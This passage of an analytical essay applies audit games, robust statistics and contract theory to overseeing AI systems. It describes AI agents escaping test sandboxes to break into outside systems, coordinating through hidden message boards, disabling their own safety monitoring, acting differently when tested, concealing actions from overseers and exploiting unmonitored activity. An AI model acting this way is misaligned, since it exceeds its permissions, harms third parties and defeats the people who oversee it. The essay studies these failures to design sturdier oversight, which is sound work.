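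Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned AIs to future work, and their designer decides once, with no chance to learn from the results. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers partial alignment and proves that handing over every type of decision requires near-perfect alignment if the AI's values differ from the designer's. Handing over selected types can still be rational with a moderately misaligned AI if its better knowledge or wider abilities bring large enough gains.

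The designer in *Friend or Foe* doesn't need to estimate the AI's utilities, but does need to know how much the AI can learn from its data. A capable AI may infer more from permitted data than the designer thought possible. If it can identify patients who are certain to be harmed, the worst case in the restricted example is −1/6, three times the loss the designer had accepted.

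## Attacks the model leaves out

Robust policies allow for mistakes about what the AI wants, but they all assume the AI chooses from the columns of the overseer's table. A real system may be able to take actions that have no column. Omitting an action is a worse problem than getting a loss figure wrong, because nothing in the table helps the overseer work out how much the omission matters.

### A violation with no column

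Suppose the AI from the example with violations A and B can also commit violation C, which causes a loss of 20. C might be passing customer records to an outsider. An audit for A examines the program and an audit for B examines the test reports, so neither would find C.

| | AI commits A | AI commits B | AI commits C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer audits for A | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| Overseer audits for B | 6 | 0 | 20 |

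An overseer who hasn't thought of C solves the game using only the first two columns, audits for A two days in three, and reports a ceiling of 2. The true worst case is 20, and no other audit probabilities would lower it, because both entries in the last column are 20.

Leaving C out has the same effect as entering its losses as 0, because a column of zeros doesn't change the calculation. The earlier bound, by which an error of at most e in the entries adds at most e to the loss, therefore holds with e = 20. But the bound is only useful if the overseer can put a number on e. For B, the overseer has an estimate of 3 and some idea of where it came from, so it can consider whether the true loss might be 4 or 5. For C, it has no estimate to question. The two-column table would be the same whether C caused a loss of 200 or was impossible.

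Ordinary safety margins don't help either. An overseer who raises both losses by 50 percent as a precaution gets a ceiling of 3, still far below 20.

The overseer might argue instead that the AI is unlikely to commit C. If the AI commits C with probability q and otherwise commits A or B, the expected loss under the 2/3 policy is

2(1 − q) + 20q = 2 + 18q.

A ceiling of 3 therefore requires q to be at most 1/18, or about 5.6 percent. If C causes a loss of 200, q must be at most 1/198, so the overseer can't tell how rare C has to be without knowing how much harm it does. Any limit on q is also a prediction about the AI's behavior, and the minimax calculation was attractive because it didn't need one.

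A good record is weak evidence for such a prediction. If the AI committed C at random with the same probability q each day, 53 days without C would rule out a q above 1/18 with 95 percent confidence. But an AI can also refrain for 53 days and commit C on the next. And an overseer who never looks for C can't know whether the AI committed it during those 53 days.

### A column for "anything else"

The overseer could add a single column for all the attacks it hasn't thought of, but it must assign that column a loss, say 20. If no audit covers the column, the table is the one above and the value is 20. Unlike the value of 2, this accounts for unmodeled attacks, but it doesn't help the overseer decide where to audit, because every policy has the same worst case.

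To lower the value, the overseer needs an audit that can catch unlisted acts, such as a general review of everything the AI did that day. Suppose this review prevents any loss from "anything else" but doesn't catch A or B, which need specialized checks. If the overseer runs the general review with probability r and audits A otherwise, the expected loss is 6r from A and 20(1 − r) from anything else. The two are equal at r = 10/13, which gives a value of 60/13, or about 4.6.

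| Audit policy | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | Expected loss from anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on 2/3 of days, B on 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| General review on 10/13 of days, A on 3/13 | 4.6 | 3 | 4.6 |

The overseer now uses more than three quarters of its audits on acts it can't name and never audits for B. If the AI can only commit A or B, this change more than doubles the worst-case loss.

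The 4.6 figure also depends on two guesses, the loss from an unlisted act and the share of unlisted violations that the general review recognizes. If some unlisted act actually causes a loss of 200, its expected loss under the new policy is 46. If the general review recognizes only half of unlisted violations, the overseer's best policy is to carry it out every day, and the value is 10.

Even a detection rate of one half overstates how well the review works, because the AI can choose the act that the review is least likely to recognize, as it could with the subtle security holes. To enter 0.5, the overseer has to believe that the review has at least an even chance of catching each harmful act that anyone might think of. If a single act causes a loss of 20 and always gets past the review, the worst-case loss is 20 again.

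### How actions go missing

Each kind of omitted action corresponds to something that the table with A and B takes for granted.

| Omitted action | What the table takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Attacks on unlisted targets | Only the program and the test reports need protection |
| Behavior that depends on being watched | The AI acts the same way whether or not an audit is under way |
| Finer choices than the model allows | All ways of committing A do the same harm and are equally easy to detect |
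| Sequences across rounds | The harm done on one day doesn't depend on what the AI did on others |
| Interference with the audit | The AI can't affect which audits take place or what they find |
| Coordination between AI instances | Each copy of the AI acts alone |

Some omissions are less serious than leaving out C. An AI that commits both A and B on the same day causes a loss of 3 if the overseer audits for A and 6 if it audits for B. Adding this attack to the table raises the value from 2 to 3. The overseer could have worked this out from the figures it already had, provided that neither violation makes the other more harmful. Unlisted targets such as C are more serious because their losses may be unrelated to any figure in the table.

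### Inspectors at declared sites

Iraq's nuclear program is a well-known case of inspectors working from an incomplete list. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq declared, to verify that none had gone missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found that Iraq had secretly been working to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research center that the agency's inspectors already visited, in buildings they didn't enter.

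Even if the agency had perfectly calculated its chance of detecting a diversion of declared material, the result would not have applied to the undeclared program. More visits to the same material wouldn't have helped. In the tax study, auditors were already looking for unreported income but lacked the records to find what was hidden in offshore accounts, whereas in Iraq the inspectors had no audit that covered the secret sites. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in the states that accept it. In an audit game, the protocol adds possible actions for both the inspector and the inspected state.

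### Behavior that depends on being tested

Inspectors can also examine the right object and still learn little. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and switch temporarily to a low-emission mode. More tests of the same type would only have produced more passing results. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to show that a system can defeat a test without understanding anything.

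Deception can also arise without anyone intending it. Kovařík and colleagues recount an experiment with digital organisms, simple programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to prevent fast replication, so they measured replication rates at particular times and removed the fast organisms. The population evolved to replicate slowly during the measurements and quickly the rest of the time.

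Kovařík and colleagues illustrate how such behavior affects a safety argument by imagining a company with a new coding assistant. The company runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if it finds no insecure code, and then uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to write insecure code once released. The company's conclusion from a perfect test result depends on what a misaligned assistant can do.

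| A misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes every test | Insecure programs after release | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code 1% of the time, whatever the setting | 0.004% | 100 | below 1 in 20,000 |
| Can't tell tests from real use, and picks the rate that suits it best | 37% | about 10 | 27% |
| Can tell tests from real use | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |

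In the middle row, the assistant picks the rate p that maximizes (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ · p, its chance of passing times its rate of insecure code after release. That rate is about 1 in 1,000. Tests that the assistant can't recognize therefore catch misaligned assistants nearly two times in three and make any that pass behave well most of the time. In the last row, the company learns nothing from the tests.

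The assistant can reach the last row's chance of passing without recognizing every test. If real use sometimes contains an unmistakable sign that it is real, the assistant can write insecure code only when it sees such a sign and behave well otherwise. Kovařík and colleagues show that running more tests then doesn't raise the company's chance of catching it.

They also add an action called "pretend", which serves the assistant's aims as well as possible without any risk that the evaluator recognizes it. In this version of the model, a misaligned assistant never complies, because pretending looks the same to the evaluator and is worth more to the assistant. The company decides whether to release based only on the insecure code it finds, so pretending can't affect its decision. This is violation C again, and it occurs even with a perfectly realistic test set.

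The evidence on current models is less one-sided than the theory. OpenAI studied models that often reason about how a test will grade them. *How we measure alignment* reports that these models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were on their best behavior during tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in production, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. Setting a ceiling is harder because it requires the actual rate of bad behavior in production, which OpenAI found can differ from the test result in an unexpected direction. The study also compared responses to warnings, a behavior the company already knew to look for.

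### Bets that poker programs had not modeled

Poker is a rare case in which researchers can measure the losses from missing columns, because they know the complete rules and can compare a program's model with the real game. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, players can bet any number of the chips they have left, so there may be thousands of possible actions at a single point. The strongest programs of 2016 solved a smaller game with a handful of bet sizes and treated any other bet as a similar one from that game. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) gives the example of a program that has modeled bets of 10,000 and 15,000 chips and faces one of 12,000. The size of a bet determines how many chips a player must put in to stay in the hand, so a program that reads it as another size will misjudge whether to call.

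Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, estimated the exploitability of several poker programs. Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent gains against a fixed strategy beyond the value of the game. They couldn't compute the best response in the full game, so they built a simpler opponent whose winnings gave a lower bound on exploitability. This opponent was given the program's strategy and used it to calculate how likely the program was to hold each hand. It then picked the action with the best expected result, assuming that neither player would bet again.

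One program in the study used complete information about the cards but modeled only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, and bet everything. The table gives its losses in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand).

| Opponent | Program's loss per hand |
|---|---|
| Best response using only the modeled bets | 90 |
| Simple opponent using only the modeled bets | −536 (the program wins) |
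| Simple opponent using 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds | 2,403 |
| For comparison, the loss from folding every hand | 750 |

The program was close to unbeatable within its own model, but in the real game it would have lost less than a third as much by folding every hand. The second and third rows show that the opponent's skill didn't cause this loss, since the same simple opponent lost heavily until it could use bets outside the model. With only five bet sizes, it still won 1,849. When Lisý and Bowling had the program blend its replies to the nearest modeled bets, the program still lost 1,981.

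In their tests of other programs, however, unmodeled bets made little or no difference. Programs in the annual computer poker competition saved memory by grouping similar hands and playing every hand in a group the same way. The University of Alberta's 2014 entry lost 4,789 to the simple opponent when the opponent used only bets that the program had modeled, and 4,675 when the opponent could use all 56 sizes. For the 2013 entry, the figures were 4,743 and 5,062. Lisý and Bowling conclude that simplified card information did considerably more damage than missing bets, while Schmid attributes more of the losses to the bets. The measurements are consistent with a position between the two, in which missing bets were enough to ruin a program that was otherwise sound, but the Alberta programs were already losing heavily because of errors inside their models.

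The Alberta programs' main problem was grouping hands, which is similar to giving crude and subtle security holes a single column in the payoff matrix. The equivalent problem for an overseer is therefore inaccurate entries. An overseer with poor estimates for its listed violations may gain more by improving those estimates than by searching for new violations.

The programs' matches against one another had not revealed either problem. In the 2016 competition, the matches among the top three were all decided by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Lisý and Bowling tested two of those three programs, and both lost more than a hundred times as much to their simple opponent. All three programs worked in much the same way, and none had been built to look for these weaknesses. Schmid now considers such programs mostly obsolete, because their successors re-solve part of the game during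 play.

### Violations spread over several rounds

A table for a single day also leaves out plans that only work over several days. An AI could build the two halves of a security hole on different days. Each half is harmless without the other, so the overseer's table would correctly give each day's work a loss of 0.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that reports on its own performance to a regulator for twelve rounds, some of which the regulator audits. In one strategy, the company knows the audit dates, reports honestly in those rounds and inflates its results by five percentage points in all the others. None of the five audit policies they tried ever detected this. One policy starts auditing every round after a suspicious result, but it never gets one because the company reports honestly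 whenever it is audited.

Keeping the dates secret removes this escape. In all 30 simulated runs, a regulator that drew four audit dates at random and kept them secret caught a company that inflated every report, after an average of 1.3 rounds. It also caught a company that tried to guess the dates in every run, after an average of 2.1 rounds. This is consistent with von Neumann's theorem, whose guarantee holds when the overseer publishes its probabilities but keeps the draw secret. Detection had no consequences in the simulation, though, so the company that inflated every report misreported just as much in the unaudited rounds as before.

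Secrecy doesn't help if the company can also choose the sample size for each report. The simulated regulator in this example modeled the size of the lie but not this choice. It allows for chance variation, which is larger in small samples, so it tolerates a gap of about 3 points with 1,000 people and almost 10 with 100. Burnat and Davidson show that a company could report on small samples and inflate its results by 5 points in every round without detection, even if the regulator audited every round. A minimum sample size stops this but also flags honest reports on small groups.

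### AI agents outside their test environments

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that, during an evaluation of their hacking ability, several of its models had left a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

The disclosure led the AI developer Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations in six of those runs. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the connection open, and neither of them knew. The two organizations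 that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic later found a fourth case in test sessions that the first review had missed, according to Rigsby's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident*.

Anthropic stresses that the two disclosures differ, because OpenAI's models overcame a barrier while Claude used a path that was already open. In terms of the audit game, both developers made the same omission. They had anticipated that a model might reach the internet, so they meant to cut off access. They then ran the tests with fewer safeguards than their public products have, because they assumed the models could reach nothing outside. An overseer who deletes a column because some control makes the action impossible relies on that control never failing. It would be safer to keep the column and enter the expected loss, allowing for the chance that the control fails.

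It is also hard to see how judging the models' motives would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic found no sign that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own. In most cases Claude mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. One older model continued its attack after recognizing that its target was real, but a newer research model stopped when it recognized this.

Tasks with no legitimate solution seem to have contributed. Before the July incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. In Anthropic's fourth case, according to SecurityWeek, the model had accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to abandon it, but a flaw in the test setup kept it from leaving. An AI that can't succeed by any listed action has more reason to look for an unlisted one, and the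 designers of these tests had not given the models a good way to give up.

### Agents that worked together

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents had coordinated. OpenAI had intended most of them to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another, and they shared discoveries and divided up the work. The company believes the habit came from training in which it had allowed some agents to cooperate. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the improvised message board, but the people who handled the first security response in July didn't understand its significance.

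A ceiling on expected loss calculated for one agent at a time is unreliable when agents coordinate. If 1,000 copies each have a ceiling of 2 and their losses add up, the overseer can expect to lose at most 2,000. But that total doesn't cover an attack that no copy could carry out alone.

Communication between agents also changes how often they choose an unlisted action. The six runs in Anthropic's review amount to about 1 in 23,500. If q were that small, the overseer's ceiling of 3 would hold even if C caused a loss of 23,500. But *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found the message board and that 684 attacked Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. The two companies' models and tests differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison,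 but the figures show that it would be risky to apply a rate measured in agents working alone to agents that can communicate.

Graber analyzes the incident as a mean field game, a model of a crowd so large that each member responds to the crowd as a whole instead of to individuals. The model can describe how several hundred agents reacted to each discovery that appeared on the board, but it can't produce the discoveries, which came from about a dozen agents. Graber explains why no model of this type could. Even an analyst who knows how the incident ended has to supply the new attacks from outside the game.

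### When the audit is the target

Graber's account of the agents' motives is uncomfortable for anyone who designs audits. By the time of the attack, the agents could already produce correct answers to their tasks. They were worried that the grader would also check how they had obtained them, as the published description of the test said it would. Graber proves that in the model no agent attacks unless its confidence in such a check exceeds

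η/(η + ψ + εaM),

where η is the danger that an agent sees in attacking, ψ measures how far a single attacker can alter the record that the grader would check, and εaM measures how far the group can. If η is 1 and the other two terms add up to 4, for example, the threshold is 0.2. An agent that was sure nobody would check had no reason to attack.

In the deterrence condition, a higher chance of an audit can only make a violation less attractive. Here the expected check made the attack seem worthwhile, because the agents hoped to influence its result or at least learn how it worked. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't make the check, so the attack gained them nothing. An overseer who leaves interference out of the payoff table would miss this effect and see only benefits in announcing stricter audits.

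Agents can interfere with monitoring without an elaborate plan. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes two cases from October 2026 in which agents weakened monitoring of their own behavior during ordinary software work.

Since July, OpenAI has cut off live internet access during the training of its most advanced models and extended its monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on isolation alone. The technology news site Diario TI reports that in September another model reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. The isolation had failed again, but this time the company had a second audit that could catch the result. The monitors noticed within 15 minutes, and OpenAI paused part of its training while it strengthened the barriers.

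Monitoring works only where it is switched on. According to Diario TI, OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its monitors for misaligned behavior had not been active in the evaluations where the July incident began. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that only about 75 to 94 percent of the internal activity of OpenAI's stronger agents was eligible for monitoring. An AI that knew which activity was exempt could commit its violations there.

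## Guarantees that survive unknown actions

An overseer cannot list everything an AI could do, so it wants a guarantee that also holds for unlisted actions. Economists have proved one for a related problem, in which an employer pays a worker without knowing everything the worker can do. Engineers can instead restrict a system so that unlisted actions do little harm or never happen. Both approaches rely on a substitute for the complete list, and that substitute can also be wrong.

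### Why distance from a model doesn't cover missing actions

One common safeguard against a wrong model is to consider every alternative to it, but to take distant alternatives less seriously than close ones. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, analyze this method for statisticians who distrust their own models. It scores a decision by

max over P of { average loss under P − λ · KL(P‖Q) }.

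Q is the model's probability distribution, P is an alternative, and a larger λ means more trust in the model. The distance is relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

If P gives some outcome a positive probability and Q gives it 0, the fraction divides by 0. The distance and the penalty are then infinite, so the maximum never falls on such a P. The method therefore covers every way of shifting probability among the outcomes in the model, but no outcome outside it. The same limit appears in an equivalent formula for the score, λ log(average of exp(L/λ) under Q), where L is the loss, because the average includes only outcomes that Q allows.

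Suppose the overseer models the AI as causing a loss of 6 on one day in ten and no loss otherwise. The AI can also commit violation C, which is missing from the earlier loss table and causes a loss of 20.

| λ | Score if the model rules C out | Score if C has a probability of 1 in a million | Score if C has a probability of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
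| 1 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 13.1 |
| close to 0 | 6 | 20 | 20 |

An overseer with almost no trust in the model still plans for a loss of at most 6 if the model assigns C zero probability. Giving C a small probability removes that limit, but at λ = 1 the score doubles when the probability goes from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the overseer has no basis for choosing between the two probabilities. The overseer also has to know about C to include it.

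Andrews and colleagues discuss an alternative that replaces the penalty with a fixed set of plausible distributions. In their example, two teams run an experiment, and the researcher trusts one team's data but allows the other team's data to follow any distribution. A set like this can include outcomes that the model rules out. But the researcher still has to say which outcomes are possible and how much loss each would bring, and an overseer can't do that for an attack it hasn't imagined.

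### Paying a share of output

In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) models a principal, such as an employer, who hires an agent to do some work. The principal sees the output but not the agent's action, so pay can depend only on output. Pay also can't be negative. Each action has a cost to the agent and a probability distribution over outputs. The principal knows some of these actions, but the agent's true set of actions may be any set that contains them. The principal doesn't assign probabilities to the unknown actions and judges each contract by its lowest possible expected profit.

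A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share a of output. If the principal knows one action, with expected output E and cost k to the agent, the guarantee follows in three steps.

1. The agent can earn aE − k on average, after costs, by taking the known action. Having more options can't leave it worse off, so it earns at least aE − k whatever it does.
2. No action has a negative cost, so the agent's expected pay is at least as large as its earnings after costs. Expected pay is therefore also at least aE − k.
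3. For every unit of pay, the principal keeps (1 − a)/a units of output. Expected profit is therefore at least

(1 − a)/a · (aE − k) = (1 − a)(E − k/a).

Multiplying this out gives E + k − (aE + k/a). The sum in brackets is smallest when its two terms are equal, at a = √(k/E), and the guarantee is then (√E − √k)². With E = 100 and k = 25, the best share is 1/2 and the guarantee is 25.

| Agent's share | Agent's earnings from the known action | Guaranteed profit | Profit if the agent takes the known action |
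|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| 0.4 | 15 | 22.5 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 35 | 23.3 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 13.8 | 20 |

A principal who was certain that the agent's only alternative was to do nothing would offer a share of 1/4, just enough to cover the agent's cost, and keep 75. But that contract guarantees no profit, because the agent gains nothing from the known action and might switch to a costless one that produces almost no output. Raising the share to 1/2 lowers profit by 25 if the known action is the best one available, but guarantees a profit of 25 if it isn't.

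The guarantee works because the agent takes an unknown action only if it earns more from it than from the known action, and this contract pays the agent only for output. Suppose the agent has a costless shortcut that produces slightly more than 50. The agent's half is slightly more than the 25 it would earn from the known action, so it takes the shortcut, and the principal also gets slightly more than 25. If the shortcut produced only 40, the agent would earn 20 from it and would not take it.

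Other contracts lack this protection. Suppose the known action produces 50 or 150 with equal probability, and the principal pays a bonus of 50 whenever output is at least 50. The agent's expected pay from the known action is 50, the same as with a half share of output. But a costless shortcut that always produces 50 also earns the agent the full bonus, and it leaves the principal with nothing.

Carroll proves that no contract with fixed terms has a better guarantee than the best linear one. Any contract's guarantee comes from a linear relation that sets a minimum profit for each level of pay. The proof replaces the contract with this line. The new contract pays at least as much at every output, so the agent's earnings from the known actions don't fall, and neither does the principal's guarantee. If the line includes a fixed payment, removing it raises profit without affecting the agent's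 choice. The worst case is the same even if there is at most one unknown action, so the principal doesn't have to fear a huge number of them for the result to hold. However, that one action could be anything, and the proof fails if the principal considers only actions close to the known ones.

No guarantee is possible unless the principal knows at least one action, as Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018) point out in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*. They prove another result in favor of linear contracts, for a principal who knows the cost and average output of every action but not the full distributions. Like the relative-entropy method, this result covers wrong probabilities but not missing actions. They also show that when the principal knows everything and there are n possible actions, the best contract can earn up to n times as much as the best linear one.

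The known action in Carroll's model is one the principal wants the agent to take. The principal needs to know only one such action and an upper limit on its cost to the agent, which is much easier than listing every harmful action the AI could take, as the minimax overseer must.

### What the overseer of an AI would have to know

Contract theory has begun to treat AI systems as agents. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, suggest paying for an AI marketing agent based on the profit or audience it brings in, whereas providers now usually charge by subscription or by the amount of text processed. The money would presumably go to the provider, so Carroll's argument applies to the model itself only if something the model pursues, such as a training reward, rises in proportion to output.

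It also applies only if harm lowers the measured output. Violation C, passing customer records to an outsider, doesn't make a program work worse. If an AI on a half share takes a shortcut that produces 50 and also commits C, the overseer's measured profit is 25, but the true result is 5 because C causes a loss of 20. If C causes a loss of 200, the true result is −175. This kind of contract is even less suited to violation B, the falsified test report, which raises measured output and so increases the AI's payment. An AI that produces nothing and reports 100 collects 50.

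Even when all harm shows up in output, the guarantee depends on how low output can go. Carroll sets the lowest possible output at 0. If it is −M instead, the best contract pays a share of the amount by which output exceeds −M, and the guarantee becomes

(√(E + M) − √k)² − M.

In the example, the guarantee falls from 25 to 5 if the AI can do damage of up to 44, and to 0 if it can do damage of up to about 56. The guarantee therefore disappears if the AI can destroy a little more than half as much value as the known action creates.

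The overseer also needs a limit on the AI's private gains. Step 2 assumes that no action has a negative cost, so the AI gets nothing from any action except its pay. If some unknown action could give the AI a private benefit of up to b, expected pay may be as low as aE − k − b, and the best guarantee is (√E − √(k + b))².

| Largest private benefit | Best share | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 25 |
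| 11 | 0.6 | 16 |
| 24 | 0.7 | 9 |
| 39 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 75 | 1 | 0 |

When the private benefit reaches 75, it equals the known action's output minus its cost, and no contract guarantees a profit. Carroll warns that the model is unsuitable when private benefits could be very large, as when an agent might steal all the output. The benefit b resembles the gain g in the deterrence condition. The overseer needs only an upper limit on b, but that limit must hold even for actions the overseer doesn't know about.

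The AI must also choose whatever earns it the most. Some of the purchasing assistants described earlier began breaking a rule after they learned the fine was small, and step 1 doesn't hold for a system that responds to incentives that way. Under Carroll's theorem, then, the overseer doesn't need to know the AI's actions but still needs to know both parties' payoffs.

Knowing more about the agent's costs improves the guarantee. Carroll shows that a linear contract is still best if the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of output. For instance, if every unit of output costs the agent at least 0.1, the costless shortcut that produces 50 can't exist. The best share in the example is then about 0.47, and the guarantee rises from 25 to about 31.5.

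### Drawing the share by lot

Randomizing lowered the ceiling in the audit game from 3 to 2, and it helps here too. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proved that whenever the best fixed contract pays a positive share, the principal can get a strictly higher guarantee by drawing the share at random. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, found the best way to draw it. With one known action, the guarantee is

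max over a of (aE − k)/(−ln(1 − a)).

In the example, the maximum is at a = 0.618 and the guarantee is about 38.2, compared with 25 for the best fixed share. The principal draws a share between 0 and 0.618, which is at most a with probability ln(1 − a)/ln(1 − 0.618). About 30 percent of draws fall below 1/4, where the known action would cost the agent more than it earned, and about 28 percent exceed 1/2.

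The gain arises because an action can be bad for the principal at one share and good at another. The worst unknown action against a fixed share of 1/2 is the costless shortcut that produces just over 50. If the principal happened to offer a share of 0.3, the agent would still take that shortcut, and the principal would do well, keeping 35. To keep the principal's average low over all the shares it might draw, the unknown actions have to be a compromise between those that are worst at each share.

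The gain from randomizing has no upper limit. It grows as the cost of the known action approaches its output:

| Cost of the known action (output 100) | Guarantee with the best fixed share | Guarantee with the best random share |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 38.2 |
| 81 | 1 | 4.7 |
| 98 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

In the last row, the random share guarantees about 29 times as much, but both amounts are tiny next to an output of 100.

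Unlike the AI in an audit game, Carroll's agent may see the result of the draw before it acts, but the set of actions open to it can't depend on the draw. Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, note that randomizing doesn't help against an adversary who chooses this set after seeing the contract. A worker's skills don't usually change between the draw and the job, but an AI that learns its terms and then searches for new methods may be closer to that adversary.

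### When the agent influences what the principal knows

A principal who hires repeatedly can learn some of the unknown actions. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (Liu, 2022) considers a principal who hires one agent after another and sees which action each one takes. Linear contracts remain optimal under all three of Liu's assumptions about how the agents' options are related, but the best share can change. If each agent's options are unrelated to the others', the principal has nothing to learn from earlier agents and offers Carroll's contract every time.

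With two periods and one known action, the principal should start by offering the agent a larger share if later agents have all the earlier options and perhaps more, because valuable actions are then more likely to come to light. If all agents have the same options, the principal should start with a smaller share. In that case, the first agent's choice also shows that no available action would have paid that agent better, so the principal can safely reuse the contract, which is more profitable when the agent's share is small.

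Each of Liu's agents works only once and has no reason to hide anything, but a single AI that works for the same overseer every day does. In *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, Deng and Li (2026) study an agent that chooses which of its actions to reveal to the principal. The principal believes the disclosed set is complete and offers the best contract for that set. The agent then does exactly what the principal expects, so the principal never discovers the deception. One of their examples is a software developer who hides a faster way of working while the client is planning a project.

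If the principal can't verify costs, the agent can take everything. In the example with an output of 100 and a cost of 25, the agent discloses only two options, doing nothing and doing the work at a supposed cost of 100. The principal pays 100 on average and makes no profit, while the agent keeps 75. (Deng and Li assume that the principal hires the agent even though it only breaks even. An agent that claimed a cost of 99 would not need this assumption.)

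If the principal can verify costs, the agent has to bear any cost it claims, but it can still hide its better actions or waste effort. Deng and Li prove that the agent can secure at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the largest surplus any of its actions could create. The principal's share of that surplus can be arbitrarily small. In a special case from earlier work, an agent can produce 100 at no cost and can add any amount of wasted effort. Under the agent's best disclosure, it and the principal each get about 37, and the remaining 26 is wasted.

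Carroll's principal is harder to exploit because it never assumes that the list of actions is complete. If the agent in the example claims a cost of 64, the principal offers a share of 0.8 and calculates a guarantee of 4. This guarantee is valid because the agent's true cost, 25, is below the claimed cost, but it is much lower than the guarantee of 25 the principal could have had if the agent had reported the true cost. Understating the cost would be more dangerous, because the principal would then overestimate what the agent earns from the known action.

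The overseer in an audit game is closer to Deng and Li's principal if it builds its loss table from what the AI did in tests. If the AI never commits C during those tests, the table omits C and the overseer calculates a ceiling of 2.

### Capping what any action can cost

An overseer can limit the damage from unknown actions instead of allowing for them through the AI's pay. Suppose technical controls keep the loss from any unmodeled action to at most 5 a day. These controls might restrict how much money the AI can spend, how many customer records it can read, or how many machines it can change without a person's approval.

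| | AI commits A | AI commits B | AI does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer audits for A | 0 | 3 | at most 5 |
| Overseer audits for B | 6 | 0 | at most 5 |

The ceiling is now 5. The earlier column for "anything else" had the same form, but its entry of 20 was a guess about attacks nobody had thought of, while the 5 is based on controls that the overseer can design and test. Liu mentions a similar assumption in Antic's (2021) work on contracts, where the principal knows a lower limit on how productive any unknown action can be.

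The cap also makes it less risky to use audits for a general review of the AI's work. Without a cap, such a policy had a ceiling of 4.6 only if the review recognized every unlisted violation. With the cap, the overseer's best policy is to audit for A on 52 percent of days, audit for B on 5 percent, and run the general review on the other 43 percent. The ceiling is then 2.86 if the review catches every unlisted violation, and still 5 if it catches none.

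Limiting what the AI can do also prevents useful work. A limit on customer records, for example, stops an honest AI from correcting an error that affects every customer, and the overseer loses the value of that work even if the AI would never have misbehaved. Lowering the cap reduces the ceiling, but not below 2, because the AI can still commit A or B.

A cap also depends on the controls holding against attacks nobody has imagined, including attacks on the controls themselves. If the AI can get past the controls with probability f and then cause a loss of 200, the worst-case expected loss is 5(1 − f) + 200f, or 5 + 195f. This stays below 6 only if f is under about 0.5 percent. The developers whose models reached the internet during tests had underestimated f.

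The controls may also limit a quantity, such as the number of records, rather than harm itself. A cap of 100 records a day does little if one of those records contains an administrator's password. A cap of 5 records a day per copy of the AI allows one copy 500 records over a hundred days, or 1,000 copies 5,000 records in one day, and possibly more if the copies coordinate.

### Blocking what the overseer doesn't recognize

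A stricter control allows only actions that the overseer has approved in advance. Computer security specialists call the list of these actions an allowlist. The overseer can complete an allowlist, unlike a list of attacks, because it decides what goes on it. If the control works, C never happens, its column contains only zeros, and the ceiling is 2 again.

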